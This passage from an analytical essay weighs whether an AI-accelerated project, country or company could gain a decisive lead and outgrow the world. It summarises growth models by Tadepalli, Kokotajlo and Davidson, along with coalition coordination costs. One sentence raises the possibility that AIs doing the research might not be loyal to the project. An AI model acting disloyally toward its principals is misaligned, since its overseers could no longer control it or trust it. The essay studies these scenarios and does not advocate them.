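Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses a different model and reaches a more even conclusion. In this model, progress requires AI to take over more research tasks and each chip to do more of the work that AI can already do. Progress accelerates by itself only if the return to research effort is above 1 for both. The central estimates are 3.45 for taking over tasks and 1.07 for work per chip, and the acceleration occurs in 49% of simulations. Tadepalli leaves out compute for experiments, so the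 chance of acceleration is probably lower if experiments are a bottleneck.

The research exponent could tip this balance. Both returns are proportional to it, and the estimate of 1.07 comes from a period when people did nearly all the research. If the exponent were 0.7 for people but only 0.6 for AI copies, the return would fall to

$$1.07\times\frac{0.6}{0.7}\approx0.92$$

and progress would slow down over time. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a study from a research group that works on advanced AI, also makes acceleration depend on this return being above 1. In all these models, therefore, a coordination cost could decide whether a leader pulls away, even though it would never make a larger research team slower than a smaller one.

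An acceleration might also be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues think AI could improve quickly at tasks that a computer can check, such as optimizing code, and much less at messier work. A project whose AI improved this way might hold most of the world's AI capability long before it produced most of the world's output.

### How large a lead has to be

Even without such an acceleration, a small lead could be enough if technology everywhere advanced much faster. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that a leader could gain enough of an advantage to dominate the world even if, as many people expect, AI spreads gradually and rivals are only slightly behind and ready to form coalitions against the leader. If a 30-year technological lead would have been decisive in the past, and AI makes technology advance 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of 0.3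 to 3 years would be worth as much. A project could protect its lead by keeping its discoveries secret.

By this standard, the gap between countries looks more dangerous than the gap between laboratories. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months, which is within Kokotajlo's range. The median lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index has lasted only about seven weeks.

However, these lags might shrink as technology sped up. If rivals also learned to copy ten times as fast, a seven-month lag would become three weeks, and the leader would be no further ahead in technology than it is now. The argument therefore works only if discoveries speed up much more than leaks do. Kokotajlo later wrote that one of his key arguments had an important flaw.

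Tom Davidson made a different case in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which he describes as speculative. Growth is now roughly exponential, so countries that grow at the same rate keep the same shares of world output. Once AI and robots can do nearly all work, output can go into making more workers, and growth may speed up as an economy gets larger. He models output as

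$$Y(t)=\frac{Y_0}{1-kY_0t}$$

where $Y_0$ is a country's starting output and $k$ sets how strongly size raises growth. Suppose one bloc starts with 60 units and the other with 40, they don't trade, and $k$ is 0.001. They first grow at 6% and 4% a year. The larger bloc's share rises from 60% to 69% after ten years, 86% after 15 and 93% after 16. Soon after that the formula gives infinite output, so some physical limit would have to intervene.

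A cost of size would have to be large to stop the larger bloc from pulling ahead. It would have to cut that bloc's growth rate by a third, from $60k$ to the smaller bloc's $40k$. If it halved the larger bloc's growth rate, the smaller bloc would overtake it.

The United States produces about a quarter of world output at market exchange rates. If it stopped trading, the rest of the world could form a bloc and outgrow it, so Davidson concludes that a country would first have to produce more than half of world output. He points out that Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution and thinks a similar change would take the United States to about 70%. A 25% share can't rise eightfold, but if American output rose eightfold relative to the rest of the world's, the share would reach 73%.

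Davidson considers copying the most serious obstacle. American companies would compete to sell their AI abroad, and German engineers, for example, might use it to build robots in German factories, which would then build more robots there. To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that made its own companies richer. He thinks a leader would manage this only with a large, well-coordinated effort, most likely by the United States and its allies extending their export controls on chips. Coordination costs inside the leading country therefore work against its dominance.

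A reader who replied to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expected, like Bostrom, that leaks would slow once AIs did the research. On this view, even a small country with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow the rest unless others attacked it or cut off its trade. But thieves could still copy a model's weights, and the AIs might not be loyal.

Davidson thinks that a single company could outgrow the world too, though he considers it unlikely. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It would then have to acquire more factories, machines and other physical capital than the rest of the world, which has about \$400 trillion worth. If it bought \$1 trillion worth and doubled it every month, it would have \$512 trillion after nine months:

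$$1\times2^9=512$$

He expects doubling to take about a year just after AI matches human abilities, and would bet against such fast doubling at that stage. At a doubling a year, the company would take almost nine years to pass \$400 trillion, even if no one else grew, and by then it might have lost its monopoly. He now finds faster doubling more plausible than he did before, if AI research first accelerates itself.

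Davidson expects a company to be better coordinated than a country, and so to find it easier to refuse sales that would help its rivals. That is reasonable for a firm of today's size. But a company with half of the world's physical capital would have to run thousands of unrelated businesses, and the economics of the firm does not settle whether it could stay so well coordinated.

### What rivals pay

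Rivals also face costs of size, and only the difference between their costs and the leader's affects the growth gap. In the first example, a cost that cut the project's growth from 60% to 30% increased the time it needed from 7.9 years to 17.6. If the same cost also cut everyone else's growth from 10% to 5%, the project would need 13.8 years.

Small rivals avoid some of the drawbacks of a large organization but lose the benefits of working together. If 1,000 researchers are split equally among ten laboratories that share nothing, and the research exponent is 0.7, each laboratory progresses a fifth as fast as one project with all 1,000. With an exponent of 0.4, each progresses two fifths as fast. A lower exponent means that researchers in a large project get in one another's way more, so its smaller rivals lose less by staying separate.

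Rivals could catch up by sharing their research, chips and markets. In Davidson's model, a bloc with 75% of world output could lose up to two thirds of its growth to poor coordination and still keep pace with a leader that has 25%. But if the bloc split into four equal parts that did not trade with one another, each would have about 19% of world output, and the leader would grow faster than any of them.

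A coalition also has agency costs, because its members want different things. For example, ten countries might agree not to trade with the leader. Each could earn \$20 billion by breaking the agreement, but each breach would strengthen the leader and cost every one of the ten \$5 billion. A country that breaks the agreement therefore gains \$15 billion from doing so. If all ten break it, each gains \$20 billion, loses \$50 billion, and ends up \$30 billion worse off. The coalition would need inspections and penalties to prevent this. A project run by copies would not need them if the copies really did share one set of goals.

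A leading coalition could break up too. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them join together and outgrow the other 49, nothing prevents 26 of the 51 from doing the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first coalition. Forethought suggests that a shared ideology, or agreements that AI makes enforceable, could reassure them. This risk is smaller for a single country, because its government can stop one part of the economy from breaking away.
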